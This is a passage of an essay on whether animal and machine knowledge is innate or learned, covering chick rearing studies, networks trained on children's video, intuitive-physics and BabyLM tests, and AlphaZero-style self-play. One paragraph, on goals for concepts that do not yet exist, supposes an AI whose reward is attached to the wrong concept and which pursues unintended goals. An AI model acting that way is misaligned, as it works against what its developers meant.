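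*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, explains the finding with Byrnes's two subsystems. It argues that in the learning subsystem, the number of cell types grows more slowly than the number of neurons, while in the steering subsystem it grows faster. The number of types is proportional to Nᵇ, where N is the number of neurons and b is below 1 for learning regions and above 1 for steering regions. A region with 100 times as many neurons would have 10 times as many types if b were 0.5, and 1,000 times as many if b were 1.5.

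The preprint uses swallowing to show why innate behaviour might need such variety. A circuit in the brainstem has to activate dozens of muscles in the right order and coordinate them with breathing so that food doesn't enter the airway. This circuit shares little with those for vomiting or shivering, so each may need its own cells. A larger cortex, by contrast, could contain more copies of the same circuit. This might help explain how the human lineage doubled the size of its cortex relative to that of chimpanzees in only 6 million years.

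The preprint credits Byrnes with inspiring the concept and helping with the writing, so it is not independent support for his view. The cell counts come from separate work, but they don't show that the cortex learns from scratch. The large networks that Shuvaev and colleagues built from a compressed genome had nearly identical units, but they could play a video game without training because their connections encoded the skill. A cortex with few cell types could likewise start with useful connections. The counts are better evidence that the brainstem and hypothalamus contain many specialised circuits.

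### Is the cortex really useless at first?

The most direct objection is that cells in the visual cortex already prefer lines at particular angles before an animal has seen anything. One commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that this happens even in animals with their eyelids sewn shut. Byrnes asked whether it would happen without retinal waves, which he thinks could serve as artificial training data. The commenter answered that blocking the waves badly disrupts the visual cortex.

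That answer supports Byrnes's theory but doesn't prove it, because activity can help cells mature without causing any learning. The answer also makes the theory harder to test. If anything the cortex can do at birth might have been learned in the womb, a capable newborn is no longer evidence against the theory. The theory would fail if a cortex that had developed without any such activity could immediately guide useful behaviour.

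The commenter also asked why natural selection would leave the cortex useless instead of giving it a head start, such as the ability to recognise edges, which animals have needed for as long as they have had eyes. Byrnes's answer concerns how some brain regions mix their inputs. The human cerebellum contains about 50 billion tiny granule cells, more than half of the neurons in the brain, and each combines a few incoming signals. Byrnes argues that, within a small neighbourhood, which cell receives which signals is random. Genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of a similar layer.

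If he is right, the genome can't set the next layer of connections in advance. Suppose a certain granule cell combines a sound with a touch in one animal and a sound with a smell in another. A gene that connected this cell to the leg muscles would make the two animals run in response to different things, so each animal has to learn what its own cells respond to.

The argument is fairly strong for the cerebellum but weaker for the cortex. Neighbouring cells in the cortex often respond to similar things, so the genome could use a cell's position as a guide even if the exact connections were random. The commenter also denied that the connections between cortical layers are random. Byrnes has said that his wider theory would still hold if the cortex started slightly better than chance, because nearly all the information in an adult's cortex would still come from learning. This is probably true,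 but it is a weaker claim than saying the cortex learns from scratch.

It is also hard to say which state of a brain counts as its initial state. An engineer sets a network's initial weights and then trains it, whereas a brain grows, fires, learns and prunes its connections all at once. The commenter asked whether the initial state is the one at the first synapse, at birth or at some other time. Byrnes answered by imagining a computer program that does the same useful things as the cortex, for the same reasons, and asking whether that program would learn from scratch. This is a sensible question for someone who wants to build such a program, but a biologist still wouldn't know when to measure. A more practical test is whether the cortex ever produces useful signals before its own activity has changed its connections.

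The main objection in the zebra's case is that precocial mammals may use their cortex at birth. Rat pups and human babies are altricial, so a cortex that does little in their first days might do much more in a foal, which is born at a later stage of brain development. Brain size may matter too. Cannell argues that rats and rabbits can do a great deal without a cortex, while cats and dogs depend on it more, and primates more still. A horse's brain is far larger than a rat's, so the decorticate pups are a poor guide to what a foal could do without its cortex.

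Imprinting is only indirect evidence, because it shows a precocial bird using its pallium within days of hatching to store memories rather than to walk. The direct test would be to briefly switch off the cortex of a newborn lamb or foal, for instance by cooling it, and see whether the animal could still stand, walk and find the udder. If it could, the brainstem and spinal cord would be enough for a precocial mammal's first steps. If it couldn't, Byrnes would have to show that the cortex had learned to help before birth.

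Premise 4 fails even if Byrnes is wrong about some of this. Imprinting shows that a newborn can combine innate preferences with memories that no gene could contain, so we can't infer from a foal's ability to walk how much of its other knowledge is innate. But that doesn't mean all its other knowledge is learned.

### Goals for concepts that don't exist yet

Byrnes studies the brain because he thinks researchers may eventually build AI with a similar design. Suppose they want such a system to try to cure Alzheimer's disease. Before the system learns anything, it has no concept of the disease for them to attach a reward to. After it has learned, the concept is somewhere among a huge number of unlabelled connections, which keep changing. If the researchers attach the reward to the wrong thing, they may get a capable system that pursues a goal they never intended.

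The genome faces the same difficulty. A scientist may feel ashamed of making a mistake in front of a colleague she admires, but no gene can specify which of her brain cells will represent "colleague". The preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2026) calls this a symbol grounding problem. It proposes that circuits it calls Thought Assessors learn to predict the steering subsystem's reactions from activity in the cortex. If a child flinches whenever something hits her, one of these circuits learns which thoughts come before a flinch. Later, the thought of a blow can activate the circuit by itself, so the innate reaction is now attached to a learned idea. The Asterisk essay is sympathetic to Byrnes but describes his theory as "far from validated in its details".

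Even if the theory is right, it doesn't let designers specify whatever goal they like. Natural selection favours animals that leave many descendants, but the genome can't directly reward the idea of leaving descendants, which some people never form. It rewards things such as food, warmth and company instead, and people who pursue these don't always have children.

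## Animals and networks given the same experience

In Byrnes's theory, a general learner in the cortex acquires most of what an adult animal knows. Whether it could do so depends on how much it can learn from what a young animal sees and hears. Researchers can test this by training neural networks on the same sights and sounds.

### Why the input has to match

People often say that networks need far more data than animals. Image networks train on collections such as ImageNet, which has millions of pictures in over 20,000 categories, while a chick can learn to recognise the only object it has ever seen. The chick and the network also differ in how they learn, so either their experience or their way of learning could explain why one does better. In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024) therefore say that for a fair comparison,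 the animal and the machine must grow up in the same surroundings and take the same test.

A chick that lives with one object also gets more visual experience than it might seem, because it sees the object from constantly changing positions. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) estimates that if a brain learns from a new image every tenth of a second and the chick sleeps half the time, it gets about 430,000 images on its first day. At that rate it would have about three million after a week, which is not obviously fewer than ImageNet contains.

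Even a perfect match between network and animal shows only that the experience contained enough information for a learner of that design. The animal may have gained the same ability another way, for instance by inheriting it.

### Chicks that grow up with one object

Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University works with chicks because they can look after themselves from hatching and so can be raised alone. This allows a strict form of controlled rearing, in which the experimenter decides everything the animal sees.

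*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* describes how 35 chicks were raised and tested. The eggs developed in darkness, and experimenters wearing night-vision goggles moved each hatchling to its own white plastic chamber, 66 cm long and 42 cm wide. Two of the walls were screens. For the first week, the screens showed a single virtual object turning through a 60° range of views, and the chick imprinted on it. In the second week's test trials, one screen showed that object from a new angle and the other showed an unfamiliar object. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time with the familiar object.

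The chicks did well on the familiar range of views and on all 11 new ranges. The task was hard because of the shapes of the two objects, which came from an earlier study of rats. Turning one object can change the image more than replacing it with the other.

Pandey, Wood and Wood then built a copy of the chamber in a video-game engine. A virtual chick moved around in it, turning and tilting its head, while a camera on its head took ten small pictures a second. For each of the four conditions in which real chicks had grown up, the researchers collected 80,000 pictures, or a little over two hours of recording. They trained transformers on these unlabeled pictures with the same 300-millisecond learning rule that the laboratory later used for retinal waves.

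A network like this can't walk over to a screen, so the researchers tested it differently. They froze the network and trained a simple classifier on top of it to tell the two objects apart, using labelled pictures of both. When the classifier was trained on pictures from 11 of the 12 ranges of view and tested on the twelfth, the networks did as well as the chicks or better. When it was trained on only one range and tested on the other 11, they were still about level with the chicks.

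Untrained networks did worst, and performance rose steadily as the number of training pictures increased from 1,250 to 10,000 to 80,000. Larger networks needed no more pictures than smaller ones, though a network with only one layer did worse than the rest. Convolutional networks beat the transformers by 7.3%, so their built-in assumptions probably helped, but the transformers succeeded without them.

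### How closely the experience matched

The networks went through their 80,000 pictures 100 times, for a total of eight million presentations, compared with about three million images for a chick in a week. These totals are close enough that the old complaint about networks needing far more data than animals doesn't apply here. But the chick's images were nearly all new, while the networks saw the same two hours of images repeatedly.

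The classifier is a bigger problem because it had labelled examples of both objects, whereas a chick first sees the second object during the tests and nobody tells it which is which. The researchers also tried a version without labels, which scored significantly above chance. This is good evidence that the network contained the information, but scoring above chance is a weaker result than matching the chicks.

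The networks also learned passively, from pictures in a fixed order, while a chick chooses where to go and what to look at. They started from random weights, whereas a chick hatches after days of retinal waves, which might have given it a head start that no simulation of the chamber includes.

Chicks need the right visual experience to recognise objects, though this does not show that they learn in the way the networks did. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* compares chicks raised with an ordinary solid-looking object and chicks raised with a line drawing of one. The first group recognised their object and the second group failed. An ability that was complete at hatching should not depend on what the chicks saw in their first week, so learning or some other effect of experience must be involved. To show that chicks use a rule like the transformers',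 we would want networks trained on line drawings to fail too. Two learners can succeed at a task for different reasons, but they are less likely to share an unusual failure by accident.

### A task on which the networks failed

Garimella and colleagues gave chicks and machines a harder problem. For five days, each chick saw one object rotating in front of one background picture. Because the object never appeared without that background, a learner that only recorded which things appear together would treat the two as one object. The experimenters then showed the object on new backgrounds and from new angles, next to an unfamiliar object.

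The chicks recognised their object well above chance in every combination of backgrounds and at every angle. On simpler trials, where the alternative was a blank screen, they spent 84% of their time by the object, and no chick spent less than 68%.

Garimella and colleagues instead put networks into virtual chicks that could move, turn, and look up and down, and trained each one by reinforcement learning for a million steps. The reward at each step was the share of the virtual chick's view that the object filled, so moving closer increased the reward. All the agents with the simplest network learned to find and approach the object, as imprinted chicks do. But none of the agents, whichever network they had, solved the test, because they had learned to rely on the background. When both objects were on the familiar background, or both on a new one, the agents with the simplest network chose at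 random.

The failure may come from the reward rather than the networks. During training, an agent earned the same reward whether it headed for the object or the background, so the reward did not encourage it to separate the two. The object's rotation could have helped to separate it from the background, and chicks evidently use some cue of this kind. A network that learned from movement as well as reward might do the same. Still, something in the chick makes it treat the moving thing as an object, and this may be as innate as its attraction to animal-like movement.

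Wood draws a much bolder conclusion from his laboratory's work as a whole. In the International Congress of Infant Studies' *Solving the origins of knowledge*, he compares the developing brain to a protein folding into a low-energy state. He says that "blank slate" networks with no innate knowledge develop the same object recognition as chicks, and that virtual fish learn to swim in shoals because a fish that stays with its neighbours can predict what it will see next.

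But the networks were not blank slates. Engineers chose the 300-millisecond window because nerve cells keep firing for about that long after an image, and they gave the agents a reward for approaching the object, which amounts to an innate drive to imprint. Samantha Wood (2026), who runs these experiments with him, put it more cautiously in the summary of a conference talk, crediting the results to flexible, general networks coupled with "structured, domain-optimized bodies". On that account, evolution supplies a good deal through the body rather than through the brain's connections.

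### Networks trained on what children see

Researchers can't raise a child in a chamber, so they record what children see at home. The best-known recordings, SAYCam, come from three children who wore a head camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. They total 472 hours, of which 194 come from one child, known as S. If a toddler is awake for ten hours a day, S's recordings add up to about 19 days of waking time.

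Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained general-purpose networks on these recordings, without labels, to see how much a network could learn from a child's view without strong built-in assumptions. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, credit this work with showing that such networks learn meaningful representations of objects. One common test, described in *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025), uses 58,000 frames from S's own recordings, sorted into 26 classes, mostly by what the child was looking at.

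In 2024, Wai Keen Vong, Lake and colleagues trained a network on video frames from S together with what people were saying at the time, so that it could learn which words go with which things. They relied on hand-made transcripts, which existed mainly for part of one child's recordings. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025), Vong and Lake used automatic transcription to get seven times as much data, covering all three children, which let them repeat the study on each child. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) treats it as established that a network can link words to objects from an infant's natural input, but treats how robust and general this learning is as an open question.

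Poor generalisation is a serious weakness of these networks. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) reports that a model trained on SAYCam did very poorly on video from adults' head cameras. The adult collection covers 923 people at 74 sites, while SAYCam covers three babies in four homes, and adults see things from a higher viewpoint. By contrast, a child who learns what a cup is at home will usually recognise one in a café.

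A newer model did much better. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, used BabyView, a larger collection with 868 hours of video from 34 children. Their network receives one complete frame and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and has to fill in the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the few patches from the second have to show how things moved.

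After training the network, the researchers probed it by making small changes to a picture. To find the outline of a cup, for example, they would shift one patch of it and check what else the network predicted would move. The rest of the cup should move too, and the table should stay still. They estimated depth and motion in similar ways, without training on any labelled examples.

The network judged which of two points was further away with over 90% accuracy. Its tracking of moving points through real video was competitive with that of systems trained on labels for that task. It found the outlines of objects about as well as some systems trained on labels for that task, though not as well as the best. A version trained on only 132 hours of recordings from one child, equal to about 13 days of waking time, performed similarly on most tasks. So did a version that went through those recordings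 just once, roughly in the order they were made.

Aw and colleagues also tested whether the network could predict what happens when a hand pushes, lifts or pulls away an object. It scored close to 100% in almost every category, but the test was fairly lenient. The researchers showed the network where the hand would end up, and counted a prediction as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the unchanged first frame was. The network processes only two frames at a time, so they couldn't test whether it had learned that hidden objects continue to exist.

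We can't tell from these scores how far the network is behind children, because no children took the tests. Aw and colleagues assumed that people would get nearly everything right and compared the network with the best specialised systems instead.

They also say clearly how much they built in. Performance dropped substantially when they hid equal amounts of both frames, so the network owed much of its efficiency to the choice to hide unequal amounts. They call their position "architectural nativism", the view that knowledge is learned using innate learning machinery and innate procedures for querying it. They think this machinery is compact enough to fit through Zador's genomic bottleneck and is consistent with Sutton's bitter lesson, because evolution could have found it by search.

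The model shows that a few weeks of what a child sees can be enough for a learner with the right machinery. Its abilities also emerged in an order that psychologists could look for in infants. Judgements of depth came first, reaching 80% of their eventual improvement after 4.6% of the training, and the outlines of objects came last, after about 70%. If infants acquired these abilities in the same order and at similar relative rates, it would be more likely that they learn in a similar way. Aw and colleagues warn that the order partly reflects how hard each test was, so a proper comparison would need matching tests for infants.

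### Physics from watching videos

Infants under a year old look longer when a solid object seems to vanish or jump from place to place. Elizabeth Spelke, Renée Baillargeon and other psychologists take this as evidence of core knowledge, a small set of innate systems for reasoning about things such as objects, number and other agents. A network that learned the same expectations from video would show that they don't have to be innate.

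*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested V-JEPA, a network developed by Meta. V-JEPA learns by predicting its own summary of the hidden parts of a video instead of every pixel, so it can leave out details that nobody could foresee.

The researchers tested the network on pairs of films that were identical except that one contained an impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen lifts. The network predicted the next few frames, and the researchers used the size of its error as a measure of surprise. They counted an answer as correct if the error was larger for the impossible film, so guessing would score 50%.

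V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of computer-generated films, and 66% and 62% on two other collections. Untrained networks stayed near chance on IntPhys. A version trained on only 128 hours of tutorial videos still scored over 70% on every property IntPhys tests. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a network needs no hardwired core knowledge to understand intuitive physics.

The version trained on 128 hours watched each hour about 2,000 times, because the researchers kept the total amount of training fixed at the equivalent of 30 years of video. No infant does that, although a brain might replay some of its experience in sleep. The network did well on tests of whether objects continue to exist and keep their shape, but the researchers found no significant gain over untrained networks for collisions or solidity. Solidity, the rule that one object can't pass through another, is also supposed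 to be part of infants' core knowledge.

Later tests were much less favourable. IntPhys 2, a newer collection, has more realistic scenes with moving cameras and changing light. Su and colleagues used it to test the 128-hour network, V-JEPA 2 (a successor trained on over a million hours of video) and their own V-JEPA trained on SAYCam. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) trained another V-JEPA on BabyView and tested it on the original IntPhys.

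| Training video | Test | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| About two million internet clips | IntPhys | 98% |
| 128 hours of tutorials | IntPhys | Over 70% on every property |
| 868 hours from children (BabyView) | IntPhys | About 55% |
| 128 hours of tutorials | IntPhys 2 | 54% |
| Over 1.7 million hours of mixed video | IntPhys 2 | 52% |
| 472 hours from children (SAYCam) | IntPhys 2 | 50% |
| None (human adults) | IntPhys 2 | 96% |

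Neither more video nor video from a child's point of view made a difference on the harder test. Su and colleagues suggest that the networks may also need to act, which would fit Sutton's view that learning comes from acting and observing the results. A child who pushes a cup knows what she did and sees what follows, but a head camera records only what follows.

A network may get the right answer for the wrong reason. To check for this, Xu and Cai marked where and when each impossible event became visible and tested whether the network's surprise occurred there. Of 150 pairs from another collection, an early version of their network got 66 right by the usual measure. In 19 of those 66, it was not more surprised at the marked spot, so the correct answer came from elsewhere in the picture. On one type of event, the SAYCam network's score fell from about 80% to 54% when they counted only surprise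 at the marked spot. The usual measure can also miss real surprise, because averaging over a whole film dilutes it. In 24 pairs, the network was right only at the marked spot.

*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) examines the internal activity of a large V-JEPA 2 instead of measuring its surprise. A simple classifier reading that activity could tell possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2 only about 58% of the time. The activity therefore contains a little of the relevant information, but far less than Garrido and colleagues' 98% would lead us to expect.

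Chicks keep at least one of these expectations even when their experience contradicts it, which no network could do. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), also from Wood's laboratory, describes chicks that grew up in one of two virtual worlds. In the natural world, an object that went behind a screen always came out from behind the same screen. In the unnatural world, it always came out from behind the other one. A learner that adapts to whatever it sees should have come to expect the object to switch screens, but the chicks from the unnatural world still expected a hidden object to be where it had disappeared.

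This is the best evidence in these studies that a newborn knows something it didn't learn from direct experience. A defender of learning could reply that the chicks had other evidence, since the chamber walls are still there when a chick looks away and back. But it would be strange for a learner to give that indirect evidence more weight than days of films showing the opposite. V-JEPA shows that an animal could learn from watching that objects continue to exist, but chicks apparently don't need to. It's harder to say whether human infants need to, because nobody can raise one in an unnatural world.

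### Grammar from a child's share of words

The best-known argument for innate knowledge is about grammar and is called the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front: "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" A child who had heard only short questions, such as "Is the dog hungry?", could equally conclude that the first "is" moves, and would then say "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Followers of Noam Chomsky argue that children hear too few sentences that distinguish between such rules, yet they end up with the right one, so something innate must guide them.

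The child needs some bias, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies, but it needn't be about grammar. A general preference for simple rules might be enough, if the right rule is simpler in the way the child represents sentences.

Large language models form such questions easily, but they are poor evidence about children because they are trained on so much text. BabyLM, a yearly competition first held in 2023, challenges researchers to train language models on amounts of text closer to what a child hears. It has two collections, one of 10 million words and one of 100 million. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 150,000 times the number of words in the larger collection. If a network learned the right rule from one of the BabyLM collections, without anything built in specifically for grammar, the claim that children hear too little to learn it would be hard to defend.

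According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the words in the competition's first-year text collections were of a kind a child might plausibly encounter, and much of the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia. The competition also used only English, while a child can learn any language. Researchers have since started building similar collections for other languages, and *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) extends the competition to Chinese.

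It is also unclear what a good score would mean. Tests of grammar typically give a model two nearly identical sentences and check whether it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026) calls the competition a significant step but concludes that researchers still disagree about how far such tests measure real knowledge of syntax. It adds that the training often rests on oversimplified ideas of how children learn. Children hear speech in situations where they want something and get a response, whereas a network typically learns from text alone.

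The main reply to BabyLM is that the learner's own bias matters more when the collection is small, as the sample-size formula predicts. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that with a realistic amount of input, a model is "dominated by its inductive bias", which comes from its architecture, initial weights and learning method. If such a model masters a rule of grammar, a follower of Chomsky can say that the engineers supplied the innate help. We learn little about children from the result unless we have separate reasons to think they share the model's bias.

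This is right about children, but it supports Chomsky's side less than it seems to. The transformers that researchers train on text have much the same design as those that learned to recognise an object from a virtual chick's point of view, so whatever bias they have can hardly be a set of rules for English questions. If they succeeded with 10 million words, that would be strong evidence against the need for innate grammar, but not against the need for some innate bias.

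A network that learned grammar from a child-sized amount of text would show only that a child could learn it this way. Children's mistakes are better evidence of how they do learn. If networks trained on that much text made the same errors in the same order as children, and struggled with the same constructions, the natural explanation would be that both learn in the same way. If a network reached the same final score but made errors along the way that no child makes, children would probably be learning differently.

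## Machines that learn without human examples

A language model trained on only about as many words as a child encounters still learns from sentences that people produced. Game-playing programs can learn without human examples because they produce their own data by playing. AlphaZero learned Go this way, and is therefore a favourite demonstration of learning from scratch. Google's AI company DeepMind described it in a 2017 preprint and in the journal *Science* a year later. Its outputs were useless at first, so it did learn from scratch, but its engineers had given it much more than a learning rule.

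### How self-play works

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position in a game and outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 and 1. The value is an estimate of the final result for the player whose turn it is. The weights start out random, so neither output means anything. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the cycle that improves them:

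1. From the current position, the program simulates 800 lines of play. It favours moves that the network rates as probable, that lead to positions with high values, and that it has seldom tried.
2. It counts how many simulations began with each move, and picks a move at random in proportion to those counts.
3. It chooses moves for both players in this way until the game ends. The rules then give the result, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
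4. It adjusts the network so that the value of each position moves towards the actual result, and the move probabilities move towards the counts.
5. It plays further games with the adjusted network.

Leaving out a term that discourages large weights, the error that training reduces for each position is

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ

Here z is the result, v is the network's value, πₐ is the share of simulations that began with move a, and pₐ is the network's probability for that move. If the network gives a good move a probability of 10% but 480 of the 800 simulations begin with it, the target for that move is 60%. If the network valued the position at 0.2 and the player went on to lose, the first part of the error is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44, and training lowers the value.

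The cycle can start from random weights because the rules supply some correct answers. When a simulation reaches checkmate, the program scores it using the rules rather than the network, so the search can find a checkmate one move away even if the network is useless. The network then learns to evaluate positions just before checkmate, which helps later searches find wins from further away. The opponent is always equally strong because the same program plays both sides.

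In chess, AlphaZero overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training. It then played Stockfish in a 100-game match, winning 28 games and drawing 72. It also won 90 of 100 games against a champion program for shogi (Japanese chess) and 60 of 100 games of Go against its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero.

AlphaZero learned chess from 44 million training games, generated on 5,000 specialised chips in nine hours. Someone who played ten games a day for 70 years would play about 256,000, so AlphaZero played as many as about 170 such people. DeepMind used the same algorithm for all three games but trained a separate network for each, so the network that had learned chess couldn't play Go.

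### Marcus's objection

Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaZero learned "tabula rasa", or as a blank slate. Marcus disputes this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He treats an agent's abilities as the product of its experience and its innate algorithms, knowledge, and ways of representing things. A true blank slate would have no innate knowledge or representations, and only a minimal algorithm, such as a rule for adjusting weights after a reward.

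AlphaZero had much more built in. Its programmers included the tree search, supplied the exact rules and the layout of the board, and used convolutional layers, which suit patterns that recur in different places. Silver and colleagues themselves list the rules and the board layout, along with smaller items such as the typical number of legal moves, which determines how much random exploration the program does.

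Marcus contrasts AlphaZero with an earlier DeepMind program for Atari video games, which received only the pixels on the screen, the score and the possible joystick moves. It had no built-in rules or tree search, so it was closer to a blank slate. He suspects it would have failed at Go, and infers that AlphaZero owes part of its strength to its extra innate structure. This is plausible, but he cites no experiment that tested the Atari program on Go.

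Marcus is right that AlphaZero was not a blank slate, but it is less clear that the program inherited much knowledge of any particular game beyond the rules, since its search and nearly all its settings were the same for chess, shogi and Go. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-playing method can be both general and strong. Sutton can also accept the tree search, because *The Bitter Lesson* recommends search alongside learning. Marcus answers that all these games have two players, no chance and no hidden information, so success at them is little evidence of how the method would do on other tasks. That objection is harder to answer than his objection to the words "tabula rasa".

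Engineers can test how much a built-in feature matters by removing it. A Go position has the same value when the board is rotated or mirrored, so AlphaGo Zero turned each position into eight training examples. AlphaZero, which also learned chess, didn't do this because chess lacks that symmetry. It still beat AlphaGo Zero at Go, though the two programs' training also differed in other ways.

In chess, the engineers also tried replacing their structured description of moves, which specified a piece's square and how it moves, with a plain list. This removed one piece of human knowledge from the program, which trained slightly more slowly but ended up almost equally strong.

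### MuZero and the missing rules

Marcus complained that AlphaZero could not learn the rules of a new game. DeepMind's next program, MuZero (2019), largely overcame this limitation by learning a model of the game and using it to search for good moves.

MuZero learns three functions. The first converts the board or the screen into a list of numbers called the internal state. The second takes an internal state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next internal state. The third produces move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. During training, the program feeds the moves from a stretch of a past game into the second function, one after another. It then adjusts all three functions so that their predictions better match the rewards, results and search counts from that game. The internal state doesn't have to resemble a board, as long as it leads to good predictions.

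MuZero played the board games about as well as AlphaZero, and the same algorithm was very good at Atari games. Marcus had expected that a system for both would need more innate machinery than either of DeepMind's earlier programs. In one sense he was right, because MuZero kept the tree search and added a component for the model. But this component started untrained and was much less specific than the rules it replaced.

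The software that ran each game still enforced the rules. It supplied the legal moves in the actual position and scored the result. Similarly, gravity acts on a foal whether or not its brain contains a model of falling.

MuZero also seems to plan with a model it has learned, which Sutton believes his field has yet to show. He could reply that the model is very limited. It predicts one move at a time, and only what matters for doing well in a single game.

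### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft is a video game in which players gather materials and make tools in a landscape of blocks. To get a diamond, a player has to chop wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a better one, build a furnace, smelt iron, make an iron pickaxe and dig deep underground. The game can generate a new landscape each time, so memorising a route doesn't help.

In 2022, OpenAI trained a program on a very large collection of videos of people playing Minecraft, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make diamond tools. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, learned to collect diamonds in the game without any examples of human play. Like its predecessor, which a four-legged robot used to learn to roll over, stand and walk, DreamerV3 practises mostly inside a learned model of its environment. The researchers used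 the same settings for well over a hundred other tasks, including Atari games and the control of simulated bodies.

But they gave it considerable help in Minecraft by rewarding it the first time it reached each of twelve milestones in an attempt, from the first log to the diamond. Suppose a beginner has a 10% chance of reaching each milestone by chance once it has reached the previous one. If only the diamond earned a reward, the beginner would get one in every trillion attempts on average. With a reward for every milestone, a beginner that could reliably repeat what it had learned would need about ten attempts for each, or 120 in total.

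The researchers also let DreamerV3 craft an object with a single command and made blocks break faster than usual. The program had to discover how to reach each milestone, but people had chosen the milestones, as they had for the robot that learned to stand.

### A learning rule found by search

In all these programs, people wrote the learning rule. For instance, they had the network predict the final result and decided how an error should change its weights. In 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind published a system that found its own rule.

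Each agent chooses actions and also outputs lists of numbers to which the researchers assigned no meaning. A second network, the meta-network, receives the agent's recent outputs and rewards and produces a target for each output. The agent adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets. The meta-network therefore determines both what the agent learns to predict and how it uses its rewards, but its targets are useless at first.

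The researchers let many agents learn in many games. They then calculated how a small change to the meta-network would have affected the rewards that the agents earned after learning, and adjusted the network to increase those rewards. After many repetitions, the resulting rule outperformed the human-designed rules, including MuZero's, on Atari games. It also did well on several sets of games that had not been used in the search.

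In this arrangement, an agent learns a game in an inner loop, and the learning rule improves in an outer loop. The agents start with random weights and inherit a better rule, whereas Midler and Vazquez's evolved networks inherited better initial weights and kept an ordinary rule. The arrangement is the clearest example so far of Patel's suggestion that evolution supplies a way of finding knowledge.

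Both sides can cite this result as support. Oh and colleagues applied the advice of *The Bitter Lesson* to the learning rule itself. But each new agent benefits from an outer loop it never went through, as Karpathy says animals do. Some people reply to critics like Marcus that evolution is just learning on a longer timescale. Marcus thinks this stretches the word "learning" to cover everything, and he sees evolution as a way of building machinery that contains prior knowledge. On his account, the discovered rule is innate for every agent that receives it.

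### "Zero" in language models

Since AlphaZero, "zero" has become a popular label for systems that learn without human examples. The label has a narrower meaning for two well-known language models from 2025.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check, mainly in mathematics and coding. The model wrote several answers to each problem, and training made it more likely to produce the kind of reasoning that had led to correct ones. It learned to write much longer chains of reasoning and check its own steps, and became far better at competition mathematics. "Zero" means that the model had no human-written reasoning to imitate in this phase. It could already write and calculate, because DeepSeek had started from a language model pre-trained on trillions of tokens.

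Absolute Zero, by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, also uses no human-written problems. A single model both sets coding puzzles and solves them. Each puzzle gives two of three things (a program, its input and its output), and the model has to work out the third. A computer runs the code to check the answer. The model gets no reward for setting a puzzle it never solves or always solves, and the most reward for one it solves only occasionally. This is a kind of self-play, but it too starts from a pre-trained language model.

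The starting point matters because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce. If a pre-trained model solves a hard problem 5% of the time, its chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%. A model with random weights would choose each token almost evenly from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. If the answer requires 20 particular tokens, that model would succeed about once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, which is effectively never. AlphaZero avoids this problem because even random players sometimes checkmate each other.

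The table compares what each system received with what it learned.

| System | Rules or simulator | Reward | Architecture and search | Initial weights | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AlphaZero** | Exact rules, available to the search | Win, draw or loss | Convolutional network, tree search | Random | Move choices and values of positions |
| **MuZero** | A running game, with rules unavailable to the search | Result or game score | Convolutional network, tree search, empty model | Random | The same, and a model of the game |
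| **DreamerV3 in Minecraft** | The game, with simplified controls | Twelve milestones, and small rewards for health | Network for a world model, practice on its predictions | Random | A model of the game, and how to reach a diamond |
| **Oh and colleagues' agents** | Running games | Game score | Agent network, learning rule from the outer loop | Random | How to play each game |
| **R1-Zero** | Problems and an answer checker | Correct answer in the right format | Transformer, no tree search | Pre-trained on text | Longer and more accurate reasoning |
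| **Absolute Zero** | A computer that runs code | Correct answers, and puzzles of useful difficulty | Transformer, no tree search | Pre-trained on text and code | Setting and solving coding puzzles |

### One recipe, and the price of a weak prior

AlphaZero and DreamerV3 show that one algorithm can learn many games and control tasks. Transformers provide broader evidence, since engineers first used them for translation and now train them on text, pictures, sound, protein sequences and robot movements. In 2022, researchers at Meta used one training objective, similar to that of the later V-JEPA, for speech, images and text. The method is very general, but people still adapt it to each kind of data. The Meta researchers trained a separate network for each kind and converted each into numbers in a different way.

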